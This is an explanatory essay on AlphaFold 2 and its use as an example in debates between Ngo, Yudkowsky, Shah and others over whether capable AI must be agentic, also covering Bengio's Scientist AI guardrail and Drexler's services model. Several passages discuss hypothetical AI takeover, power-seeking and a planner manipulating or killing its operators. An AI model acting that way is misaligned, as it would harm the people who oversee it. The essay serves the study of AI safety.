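# AlphaFold in the debate over AI agency and AI risk

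## What AlphaFold does and why it entered the argument about AI risk

AlphaFold is an artificial intelligence system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its chemical building blocks. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, built it, and in 2020 its second version, AlphaFold 2, was far more accurate than any earlier method. It has since become an example in the debate over AI risk. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI expect that a machine good enough at hard problems will, unless its makers take great care, end up steering the world towards its own goals. AlphaFold solves a hard problem very well without steering the world towards any goal. How strongly this counts against their view depends partly on what the system computes and partly on what it leaves to people.

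### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in about twenty kinds. A gene fixes their order. In the cell the chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Gene sequencing has made it quick to read the order of the amino acids, but measuring a single structure with methods such as X-ray crystallography can take months or years. Around 100,000 different proteins had a measured structure, compared with billions of known sequences, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). For human proteins, measured structures covered 17% of the amino acids, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

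Researchers spent some fifty years trying to calculate a protein's shape from its sequence instead. Simulating the physics took too much computation for even moderate-sized proteins. Inferring the shape from a protein's evolutionary relatives worked better, but mostly when a laboratory had already measured the shape of a close relative. Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years. The organisers hand out sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently measured but not released, entrants predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. According to the review *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy rose slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and entrants still could not accurately predict the shapes of difficult proteins.

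### How AlphaFold 2 works

The user supplies a protein's amino acid sequence. Software searches databases for similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up in a table, with a row for each relative and a column for each position in the chain. This table, called a multiple sequence alignment, contains indirect evidence about the protein's shape. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a compensating mutation in the other, so columns that vary together suggest which positions are close to each other. If a related protein already has a measured structure, that can be added to the input.

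A neural network works on the alignment together with a second table, which has an entry for every pair of positions and comes to represent how the two sit relative to each other. Information passes back and forth between the tables through 48 successive blocks. Some of the geometry is part of the design. For any positions i, j and k, the distances in a real object must satisfy

d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j),

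so the network updates the entry for each pair from the entries for the other two sides of the triangle. A final module treats every amino acid as a small rigid body floating free, starts them all at the same point, and moves and turns them into place. The result goes back through the whole network several times. For a chain of 384 amino acids this takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

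AlphaFold outputs coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely its local surroundings will match a measured structure. Jumper and colleagues checked these scores on 10,795 protein chains newer than anything in the training set. They found a correlation of 0.76 between the scores and the actual accuracy, with a fitted line that was almost one to one.

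The training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where laboratories deposit the structures they measure. In training, the network predicted the atom positions of a known protein, and its numerical weights were adjusted to reduce the difference between the predicted and measured positions. Jumper and colleagues define the training set by date, as structures released up to 30 April 2018. Press accounts tend to give a number instead. Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (2026) gives roughly 170,000, which is the number of structures scientists had worked out over fifty years. The archive kept growing after April 2018, so the training set was probably no larger than that. The number is also compatible with the lower figure of 100,000 different proteins, because the archive contains many near-duplicates.

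To get more training examples from these data, the team used a first trained network to predict structures for 355,993 sequences. They then trained a new network of the same design from scratch, drawing three-quarters of its examples from those predictions and one-quarter from the archive. This raised accuracy considerably but added no new measurements. Everything AlphaFold 2 learned about what a correct structure looks like came ultimately from earlier laboratory work or from the geometry and physics its designers built in.

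CASP14, the 2020 contest, tested the system on 87 protein domains, the compact units into which longer chains fold. To calculate their headline error figure, Jumper and colleagues laid the predicted backbone over the measured one, dropped the worst-fitting 5% of positions, and took the root mean square of the remaining distances. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångström, and the next best entrant's was 2.8. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a later review, gives AlphaFold 2's score on the organisers' combined measure as 244.0, against 92.1 for the next best entrant. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångström on 3,144 chains that laboratories released after the training cut-off and that had no close match in the training set.

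AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and the system is much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. John Moult, the biologist who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction, but Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026), points out that the phrase applies to a particular benchmark. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and it remains difficult to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to them.

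### What it leaves to people

A person chooses a protein, and AlphaFold computes its coordinates and confidence scores, then stops. It runs no experiments to check the answer and acts on nothing outside the computer. Its weights don't change with use, so earlier predictions don't affect later ones. Whether a predicted shape leads to a vaccine depends on the biologists who use it and the laboratory work they do. People also chose the problem AlphaFold works on. Moult told Randolph that DeepMind picked structure prediction because it offered a clear way to show whether the company had succeeded.

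This division of labour defines a type of result, and AlphaFold is one example. An AlphaFold-style result is a scientific success by a system that its makers trained for one bounded task, where people choose the task and use the output.

AlphaFold may well do something like search, rather than just look up answers. Jumper and colleagues read out the provisional structure at every block of the network to see how a prediction takes form. For an easy protein, the network reached the final shape within a few layers. For a very hard one, from the virus that causes COVID-19, pieces of the structure shifted about for many layers before settling, which the paper describes as searching. But training pushed the network towards shapes that match the archive, and no part of the training signal depended on what anybody later did with a prediction.

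### The claim in dispute

Much of the argument depends on the term "consequentialism", which here means selecting outputs because of the outcomes they lead to, not the ethical theory of the same name. Richard Ngo, one of the main participants in the debate, uses the example of a satellite navigator in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). The navigator is a mild case of consequentialism because it picks the route that will get the driver home soonest, and switches if a traffic jam makes another route faster. A calculator does not choose its outputs this way.

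Agency means having aims that reach beyond the immediate task and being able to pursue them over time. Someone shows agency when she saves for ten years to buy a house, changing jobs for better pay and starting again after a bad year, because each step makes sense only as part of a longer-term aim. A car's navigation system has no aim left once the car arrives. Ngo's essay breaks agency into six traits, each a matter of degree: a system's awareness of itself as part of the world, planning, consequentialism, concern with large-scale and long-term effects, internal coherence, and flexibility when circumstances change. He thinks a calculator probably has none of them and a navigation system has a little of some. Ngo does not assess AlphaFold against these traits, but on the description above it would be close to the calculator, even though its calculations are much harder.

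Ngo and his chief opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, use "consequentialism" somewhat differently. When they argued in September 2021, Yudkowsky applied the term to any plan that reliably reaches a difficult outcome, whatever produced it. In his view, a mindless machine that happened to emit such plans would be as dangerous as a scheming one. Ngo wanted to distinguish a system that only works out how a goal could be reached and writes down the plan from one that uses the same skill to get what it wants in its actual situation. AlphaFold fits neither usage because a predicted structure is not a plan. The two men disagree about systems that write plans for people to carry out.

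The disputed claim, put bluntly, is that highly capable cognition must select its outputs for their consequences. Yudkowsky's own version was more careful. He told Ngo that he thinks hard problems of the relevant kind are searches for an input whose result gets a high score, and that finding otherwise would contradict his current model of intelligence. He added that this model rules out very little in principle. He worried about what systems resembling current machine learning would become first, without special effort to prevent it.

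Nate Soares, who moderated the discussion, tried to restate the reasoning in a note of 12 September 2021. He wrote that a plan hits a narrow and distant target only to the extent that its parts all work towards that target, much as a laser works because its light lines up. In his account, ordinary training tends to produce this coordination, as it tends to produce true beliefs, because both are useful. A designer with deep enough mastery could build a mind that lacked it along some chosen dimension, but that would take deliberate work.

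AlphaFold comes up in the same note, where Soares guesses, in his own words, that Ngo would count recent progress "from AlphaGo to GPT to AlphaFold" as evidence that humanity could get what it needs without laser-like plans. (AlphaGo is DeepMind's Go-playing program and GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) Soares himself drew the opposite lesson. He thought that AI of the current kind works by piling up shallow patterns and would not be enough to save the world or to destroy it. Yudkowsky had a separate reason to be interested in protein folding, since he had long expected a superintelligence to solve it on the way to nanotechnology. He and Ngo went on to discuss how the two problems differ.

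AlphaFold cannot refute a claim about what happens by default, because such a claim allows for exceptions, but it can make the default look weaker. The training procedure that Jumper and colleagues describe includes no step to suppress agency, and none was needed. It remains unclear whether predicting a protein's shape is hard in the way that Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind.

### The people in the argument

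Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He has argued for about two decades that alignment, getting a superhuman AI to do what its makers intend, is extremely difficult. Soares, who ran MIRI in 2021, shares most of Yudkowsky's outlook and often rephrased it when a conversation stalled.

Ngo then worked on OpenAI's Futures team. He agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looks very hard, but thought people might not have to face the problem in that form, because AIs could be doing most of the alignment research by then. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) interviewed him about the essay and the conversations.

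Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and he expects AI to advance more gradually than Yudkowsky expects. Rohin Shah worked on alignment at DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, but he did not work on AlphaFold itself. When the participants answered readers' questions at the end of the series, he defended reasoning from a range of possible futures rather than from the most likely one.

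Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s, was not among the participants, but a report he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute is relevant. In it, he describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, with agents as one optional product among them.

The MIRI conversations were live, almost unedited chats in which people conceded points and rephrased claims. Yudkowsky asked readers not to report any of his replies as his main argument, because what he says depends on where the other person is stuck.

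### Timeline

- 2019: Drexler publishes his report, before AlphaFold 2 exists.
- May to July 2020: AlphaFold 2 competes in CASP14.
- 15 July 2021: Jumper and colleagues publish the full method in *Nature*.
- 5 September 2021: Ngo and Yudkowsky hold the first of the MIRI conversations.
- November 2021: MIRI begins to publish the transcripts.
- 28 February 2022: the last transcript, between Shah and Yudkowsky, appears. A question session follows on 2 March, which *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022) announces.
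- 2024: AlphaFold 3 extends prediction to the interactions of proteins with DNA, RNA and potential drugs. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and John Jumper share half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2.
- July 2026: the *Financial Times* reports that DeepMind has broken up the AlphaFold team.

DeepMind confirmed the staff moves behind that last report, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* (2026), and a spokesperson told Randolph that many of them had happened more than a year earlier. The public database of more than 200 million predicted structures stays open. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind staff who wrote the original papers have left the company, including Jumper. Others now work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or projects around Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model.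 For nine years, Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, had given every project one concrete grand challenge, but he told the *Financial Times* that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind is now also building Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of research.

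## The view that such results show capability without dangerous agency

Richard Ngo made the fullest case for reading results like AlphaFold's as good news, though he built it mostly from other examples. In his first discussion with Yudkowsky, in September 2021, he was hopeful because he expected AIs to become far better than people at understanding the world, and at some kinds of research, before they became far better at seeking power. Very capable systems could then help make later ones safe.

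### Understanding the world without the means to pursue goals in it

Ngo reasoned that a system trained mainly to make predictions gets better at whatever improves those predictions. People have a great deal of mental machinery for acting on the world to get what they want, and he thought such a system would by default lack much of it. It did not seem implausible to him that people would build AIs significantly more intelligent than humans, in the sense of understanding the world, but significantly less agentic.

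Ngo's first concrete case was theorem proving. One AI sets mathematical problems, another tries to solve them, and each pushes the other to improve. His intuition was that the solver could go far beyond any human mathematician without having goals about anything outside mathematics.

Ngo then turned to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020 and trained to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text. It could do a range of reasoning tasks but was still not very agentic, which Ngo called "some evidence" against Yudkowsky's view that reasoning and the pursuit of real-world outcomes are closely coupled. He also granted that GPT-3 supported Yudkowsky's side in an older dispute with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each domain, while Yudkowsky had expected abilities to generalise, as GPT-3's did.

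Ngo said he would have been more pessimistic if researchers could get language models to reason only by first rewarding them for success at tasks in complex simulated environments, because agency would then have looked like a precondition for reasoning. GPT-3 instead learned to reason from text prediction alone. Developers have since added a good deal of reward-based training to text prediction, so current language models support Ngo's point less clearly than GPT-3 did.

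If capability can exist without agency, there must be some reason humans have both. Ngo attributed it to our evolutionary history. Our ancestors had to spend their days surviving, in social groups that rewarded the pursuit of power. They also passed on very little knowledge through their genes, so each child had to relearn most of what its parents knew. Ngo called this the genomic bottleneck and thought it made humans better at unfamiliar tasks and more agentic. A neural network keeps what it learns in its weights and doesn't have to start again every generation. Yudkowsky agreed about the bottleneck and the struggle to survive.

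In his best-known comparison, Ngo argued from this that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be significantly easier to build than an AI equally good at taking over the world, because evolution optimised the human brain very little for science and a great deal for gaining power over other people. For example, a cheap calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, which evolution never worked on, while engineers spent decades getting robots to walk over rough ground, which evolution had optimised people to do.

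Yudkowsky accepted the comparison as literally true in a broad sense. But he replied that Ngo would overestimate how far the science could go without the rest until he knew what the two skills have in common. His analogy was a car-driving AI that can handle red cars and, inevitably, blue ones. Ngo answered that ignorance also produces the opposite mistake, because people who don't know the mechanisms behind human abilities tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky conceded this too, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be much more likely to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear.

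Ngo thought that emotions and reward signals, deeply ingrained by evolution, drive human goals, and that without them we would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. He thought mathematics was closer to pattern recognition than running a company is, since a chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation and coherence over years. Yudkowsky objected that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. But he thought someone could plausibly build a different kind of mathematician, in which a pattern-recogniser supplies ideas and a separate search program, like the one in DeepMind's game-playing AlphaZero, supplies direction. Such a system might be superhuman at formal proof without being agentic.

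### Agency by degrees

When Ngo and Yudkowsky moved on from mathematics to science, Yudkowsky gave three reasons for thinking science more dangerous. First, people have to follow and judge a scientific answer, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. Second, an AI scientist has to model the real world, because its hypotheses are about the real world. Third, on many interpretations of science, it must also design experiments, which is already a kind of planning because it means searching for a set-up whose results would distinguish between hypotheses.

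Ngo thought that modelling the world and acting on it both come in degrees, ranging from physics equations that are barely distinguishable from mathematics to humans moving about in bodies. Watching video from a body that one is steering seemed to him very different from reading a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. An AI trained on data more like the file might solve scientific problems with very little self-awareness, meaning knowledge that it is an AI and that people are training it. Almost every organism has some model of itself, but Ngo fairly strongly expected that an AI would not develop one without significant pressure to do so.

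Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said that an AI working only on observations it had no part in producing would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". But he could not think of a pivotal act, his term for an action large enough to stop anyone else from building world-destroying AI, that requires only this ability. He also thought the amount of causal reasoning an AI does matters less than whether it has the machinery for it at all, just as asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not much easier than asking them for a hundred million.

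Ngo then imagined an agent trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It becomes very good at finding patterns in the data, but it loses track of what it is doing when run for a week or a month, because long-term memory is a separate skill that its training did not develop. Ngo thought developers could get this limit automatically by choosing training environments in which a long attention span brings no advantage.

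Yudkowsky replied, from memory, that Transformer-XL, a language model, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked on stretches of about 4,000. Ngo said that a tenfold extension didn't surprise him, though a hundredfold one would surprise him a little. But even a tenfold extension would let an agent trained on day-long experiments keep going for ten days, past the week at which it began to fail in his thought experiment.

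### Where AlphaFold fits

Ngo began *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written on 25 September, by observing that AI had met several of its "grand challenges" with systems much less general than people had expected. The algorithm that met the chess challenge is essentially useless for real-world tasks. Go needed more flexible learning, but the programs that beat human players were nowhere near able to do anything else. He thought the same of the systems for protein folding and the video games StarCraft and Dota. He expected this trend to last until after AIs were superhuman at theorem proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

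Soares was right to guess that Ngo saw this kind of progress as encouraging, but protein folding was one item on Ngo's list and he did not dwell on it. He used theorem proving for the main steps of his argument because it was a clearer case, and GPT-3 because his claim was about broad understanding and GPT-3 had some breadth.

AlphaFold fits two of those steps better than either, although Ngo did not make the connection. It learned from structures that laboratories had measured without its involvement, so it is an almost pure example of the passive science that Yudkowsky placed between mathematics and active research. Evolution also did not give people a talent for working out a protein's shape from its sequence, so by the reasoning of the Einstein comparison, it should be relatively easy for a machine to surpass them at this task.

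AlphaFold gives Ngo less support on the larger question, because Yudkowsky never denied that a system can be superhuman at one task and harmless. When Ngo pointed out that AIs already beat humans at quite a few tasks without being able to search generally enough even to try to take over the world, Yudkowsky replied, "Indubitably and indeed, this is so." AlphaFold helps Ngo mainly as one example in a trend of AIs surpassing humans at tasks without becoming dangerous, and the two disagree about how long that trend will last.

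He had two reasons to expect it to last. Yudkowsky contrasted shallow cognition, which relies on many memorised patterns, with deep cognition, which is general problem-solving that carries over to new domains. Ngo saw a continuous range between them. To store more patterns, a system has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of that world. Ngo admitted that he came up with this explanation in hindsight, and that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models.

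His other reason answered an argument he expected from Yudkowsky, that the leap from chimpanzee to human is evidence that general intelligence arrives abruptly. The two species' brains are very similar and the time between them was short, so Ngo doubted that the underlying algorithms had changed much. He attributed the leap to a range of small adaptations and, above all, culture. Chimpanzees evolved with almost no accumulated knowledge to learn from, so there was little selection pressure to apply their intelligence to technology. AIs train on human culture from the beginning, so they can't get a sudden boost from discovering it.

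Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the draft, suggested other possible sources of a sudden boost. One was a lower error rate at each step of a long chain of reasoning, which might have outsized effects in engineering, strategy or persuasion. Arithmetic supports this, because a small, gradual improvement in each step can look like an abrupt improvement in the whole argument. If every step of a hundred-step argument has a 1% chance of going wrong, the whole argument comes out right about 37% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, it comes out right about 90% of the time.

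Beth Barnes, another commenter, questioned Ngo's first step. She found it quite plausible that predicting the world and influencing it share far more subtasks than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science do. If so, training for prediction builds much of what influence requires. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky was making a stronger claim, that even very good theorem proving is close to influencing the world, so her point would not be enough to defend him. Barnes said that she had not been defending Yudkowsky. Her more modest claim is still an objection to Ngo's first step, and AlphaFold doesn't refute it, because a system can predict a protein's shape without modelling anyone it might influence.

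In another conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky compared the dispute with an earlier one about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it further. Yudkowsky had written about this at length, but deep learning then produced great gains in capability without any such loop. Ngo suspected that AI would likewise make great gains without much consequentialism. He agreed that a lot of it would be very dangerous, but thought other factors could shape events in the years before AIs had that much. Yudkowsky agreed that there might well be another surprising revolution in AI, but said that expecting one to bring a particular benefit was like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball had come up right.

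### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky has long maintained that the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on any scale that includes other minds. In the first conversation he made an exception and said that here the difference mattered. An AI of village-idiot level that had trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about the Einstein level. Later that autumn Ngo turned the smallness of the gap against him. As Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed it, the argument had three claims:

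1. AIs will be better than village idiots at scientific research before anyone builds AGI, artificial general intelligence.
2. Village idiots still have the core of general intelligence that, according to Yudkowsky, chimpanzees lack.
3. It would be surprising if the limit of what narrow AI can do in research fell in the small gap between village idiots and Einsteins, since both are general intelligences with very similar brains.

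If a narrow AI becomes better at research than the village idiot, it has outdone a general intelligence without being one. The remaining gap between the village idiot and Einstein is small and involves no new kind of mind, so the AI will probably keep improving. Anyone who thinks narrow AI will never match good human scientists has to explain why it would stop within that gap.

Yudkowsky conceded that the gap was a little wider than he used to think, because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best. But he rejected the first claim. He suspected that training without much general intelligence reaches its limits below the level of the village idiot, so a narrow AI would never enter the gap. Ngo called that a strong prediction.

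Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed how GPT-3 compared with people of low intelligence. Ngo suggested that, with the right prompt, GPT-3 might produce interesting and not wholly nonsensical claims about advanced science, which a village idiot could hardly do. He then changed the comparison to a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence, to avoid suggesting a damaged mind. Yudkowsky thought that person was far above GPT-3, which could not "make sense" or invent a handaxe if nobody had ever seen one. Ngo asked whether tenth-percentile people invent handaxes. Yudkowsky replied that if they don't, GPT-3 certainly doesn't.

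Ngo proposed giving people an economics textbook for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 what inflation is and what happens to a price when supply increases. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks and that a fair comparison would have people read a thousand online arguments about inflation and learn to imitate them. He didn't think the result would matter anyway, because a future model might do about as well as an economics professor by paraphrasing arguments it had read, yet be no more able to do science than a calculator. In his opinion, many published papers were also just rearranged sentences and added up to very little progress.

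Ngo remarked that this position was not unreasonable but made it hard to find a test on which they would disagree. Later events have supported him. Any current language model would easily pass the economics quiz, but Yudkowsky had said in advance that passing would prove little. The first claim now depends on what counts as scientific research. AlphaFold does one part of a structural biologist's work better than Einstein or anyone else could by thought alone, so on that part it passed the whole human range at once. But people chose the problem and had to interpret the answers. Whether AlphaFold supports the first claim therefore depends on whether doing one part of research very well counts as doing research better than a village idiot.

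Yudkowsky also answered the third claim, though in reply to a different question. Ngo asked how much slower science would go if everyone's IQ fell by 30 points. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if such a civilisation never reached AGI, because humanity is the species that finds science barely possible. If less intelligence were enough, science would have started earlier, among less intelligent ancestors. Ngo thought humanity was instead the species that finds civilisation barely possible. People could improve spears and ploughs by tinkering, he argued, but they could not have discovered relativity that way. On Yudkowsky's account, two nearly identical brains can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for science, so a limit between them would not be odd.

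Ngo gave more weight to instincts for a particular domain. He thought a person with a natural gift for football, art or music would beat the mathematician John von Neumann at it. He offered two models of discovery. In one, a scientist has to be very goal-directed about forming and testing hypotheses. In the other, discovery depends on flashes of insight, and the pattern-matching that produces them is fairly disconnected from their consequences in the world. Yudkowsky answered that the first was true and the second false, because insights come to people who are looking where past success has taught them to look. Ngo granted that the first was probably truer of human scientists, but thought this might be because evolution had not prepared them for science. He compared the second model to sport, where a coach says what to practise and the player's intuitions improve with practice. AlphaFold's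 training looks rather like that, with DeepMind as the coach. In the same conversation, Ngo accepted that AlphaFold would do only a small part of the work of inventing nanotechnology.

### Using such systems for alignment research

Ngo wanted to use the time before dangerous systems arrive to work on alignment. In an 8 September summary of his position, he described alignment research as needing less agency than taking over the world. He also argued that a less general AI might achieve much more with human help, just as an animal that cannot evolve the ability to make a wheel could still use one that a human gave it.

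Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about using AI to solve alignment. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to do this would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than designing nanotechnology. He thought it made more sense to start with a task that required a lower level of alignment. He also expected less than five years to pass between AI of roughly human level and AI that would destroy the world if someone scaled it up. Ngo expected the first uses of roughly human-level AI to produce great wealth and many scientific advances, and the world to take the prospect of AGI much more seriously.

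Ngo believed that most of the risk of catastrophe would come from what he called open-ended reinforcement learning, in which an AI is trained by reward over long periods in a rich environment. He thought such training was a long way off, because real-world feedback is slow and rich artificial environments are hard to make. Yudkowsky did not expect the environments to be much of an obstacle, because posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it. He said he could agree with one interpretation of a safer method that combined limited tasks with human feedback, but that its safety came entirely from the tasks being bounded. Bounded tasks are also the defining feature of AlphaFold-style results.

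In November 2021 Rohin Shah drafted a summary of the debate for his *Alignment Newsletter*, and the participants corrected it by email. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* reproduces the exchange. Shah had written that Ngo thought narrow AI systems might save the world by doing better alignment research. Ngo asked him to change the term "narrow AI", because he meant all systems short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including general ones that only answer questions. He noted that humans are general intelligences, but they don't each have the power to destroy the world. He preferred to describe Yudkowsky as talking about a level of general intelligence that leads to destruction, and himself as talking about what people could do with systems less general or less agentic than that.

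Ngo also rejected an argument Shah had offered on his behalf, that narrow systems could save the world but not destroy it because people would carry out only the helpful plans. Ngo thought plenty of people would be willing to use narrow AI for things that could destroy the world. His own argument is about AIs that come to pursue their own goals, and it does not address misuse.

Yudkowsky's comment on the draft was harsher than his replies to Ngo. He wrote that AI that does alignment research better than humans is dangerous because of how powerful the work is, however it gets done, and that asking for a safely weak system to do it was like asking for water that isn't wet. Later he complained that optimists describe helpful AI too abstractly, picturing it handing over the recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. The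 complaint has some force against Ngo, who admitted in September that he had not been specific about what the alignment research would be.

### Shah and the gradual deepening of heuristics

Shah took a position between them. He agreed that consequentialist reasoning is a major source of danger, that high-impact plans need it, and that people will end up building AI systems that produce such plans. He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky for three reasons. First, he thought many imperfect safeguards raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes lethal. If a system only states its plans, for example, then a plan that kills everyone has to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't notice where it leads. Second, the reasoning is dangerous only if it is aimed at a bad goal, and he thought there was a non-trivial chance that it would be aimed well enough without much special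 effort. Third, he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest systems.

The first reason rested on Shah's expectation that the heuristics in AI systems would become less shallow smoothly, until they amounted to the kind of planning that Yudkowsky calls consequentialist. He believed Yudkowsky expected a sharper change between a large collection of heuristics and whatever carries out real planning. The difference matters for safety because a smooth path gives people a long series of slightly dangerous systems to learn from. Shah wished the debate had spent more time on whether narrow AI can do better alignment research, which seemed to him a major crux.

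On Shah's view, AlphaFold would be somewhere along that path, with heuristics deep enough for protein structures and little else, though he did not discuss it in these terms. His view gives less lasting reassurance than a quick reading of AlphaFold might, because on a smooth path the harmlessness of today's systems does not imply that systems further along will be harmless.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

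In September 2021 Ngo had also asked about a planner that only describes what would work in a hypothetical situation. Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he said that giving it the real situation would turn it into the kind of system he feared without any internal change, and that this was "only one line of outer shell command away". Ngo asked whether training could lead a planner to devote 99% of its effort to the problem and 1% to manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system designing nanotechnology devoted 1% of its effort to working out how to kill its operators, that would be lethal.

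In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, took up the idea of a safe predictor and proposed to build one deliberately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world from observations and does not act in it to please or imitate people. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty. In outline, the probability of an answer is

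P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data),

where the sum runs over the candidate theories, and a theory gains weight if it is simple and fits the data.

Weighting each theory's prediction by the theory's probability protects against overconfidence. For example, if one theory has a probability of 70% and puts the chance that an action will cause serious harm at 1%, while a rival has a probability of 30% and puts it at 40%, a system that used only the more probable theory would report 1%. The weighted answer is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or nearly 13%, which would lead a cautious operator to stop. Bengio and his colleagues want to use the system as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an AI agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. They also want it to help human scientists, including AI safety researchers,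 which would serve the purpose Ngo had in mind.

Ngo expected systems trained on prediction to lack agency by default, while Bengio wants to design systems specifically to lack it. Ordinary language models learn to imitate people, and people have goals, so a good imitator may acquire goals as well. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would treat a written sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether it is true. It would have no lasting goals and no built-in awareness of its own situation.

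Yudkowsky's argument about the shell command applies here too. A machine that can answer any question can identify which of several actions is most likely to bring about a given result. If a user takes that action, reports what happened and asks again, the user and the machine together make up an agent. Bengio acknowledges the problem but argues that the predictor is still safer than an agent because it has no stake in which answer comes out, and that laws and technical controls have to stop people from building such a loop around it. This does little to reduce the danger from misuse, but it separates that danger from the danger of an AI that pursues its own aims.

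Bengio and his colleagues give the Scientist AI a fixed training target, the correct probabilities given the data, and argue that more computing power would bring it closer to that target, making it both safer and more accurate. In 2021 Yudkowsky warned that a planner whose goals concern only hypothetical situations would need a special internal structure, and that training on hypothetical situations might not produce it. The same doubt applies to the Scientist AI, because a correct target doesn't determine what internal structure a real network will develop with limited training. AlphaFold's designers could set that question aside because their network models only proteins, so it has no model of people that it could use to steer them. A general predictor would have to model people, including those reading its answers.

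## The view that AI will arrive as services rather than agents

Ngo and Bengio both asked how a single system with broad knowledge could avoid acquiring goals. Eric Drexler had already proposed that broad ability could belong to a large collection of systems, each doing a limited job. He published this model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in January 2019. AlphaFold looks like an early member of such a collection. It is less clear what would connect the members, because a research project needs someone or something to decide which service to use next.

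### Systems as products

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler starts from how people make AI systems. Researchers produce components and techniques, developers use them to build a system for some purpose, and users apply the system. People and animals learn and act in one body over one lifetime, and Drexler thinks this has misled writers on AI into imagining a machine that learns, acts and improves itself all at once. A finished translation program doesn't need to contain the system that trained it, and it can stay the same while its developers train a successor.

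A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for somebody "in bounded time with bounded resources", as he put it in an earlier EA Global talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018). His main example is translation. A program takes in text, puts out text in another language, and then stops. Knowing psychology, history and chemistry would help it translate, so an excellent translator might know more about the world than any person does. But if its developers train it to use little computation as well as to translate well, any computation it spends on anything else counts against it. He concludes that strong optimisation for a bounded task tends to narrow what a system does, and that broad knowledge need not lead to strategic behaviour.

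The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He also argues that agents with very different goals will tend to seek resources and protect themselves, because doing so helps achieve nearly any goal. Drexler uses the first claim against the second. He replies that if intelligence can go with any goal, it can go with one that has to be met with limited resources and by a deadline. A system with such a goal would have little use for resources that arrive after the deadline.

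Drexler expects AI to speed up its own development, but he doesn't think this requires a system that rewrites itself. He reasons that if AI gradually automates all human tasks, it will also automate the rest of AI research. He cites programs from 2017 that searched for better network designs and learning algorithms within a range of possibilities that people had defined. Each improvement makes the next round of research faster, but the gains build up across many tools and laboratories. Once the services include developing new services, the collection can take on new kinds of task, which Drexler considers general intelligence.

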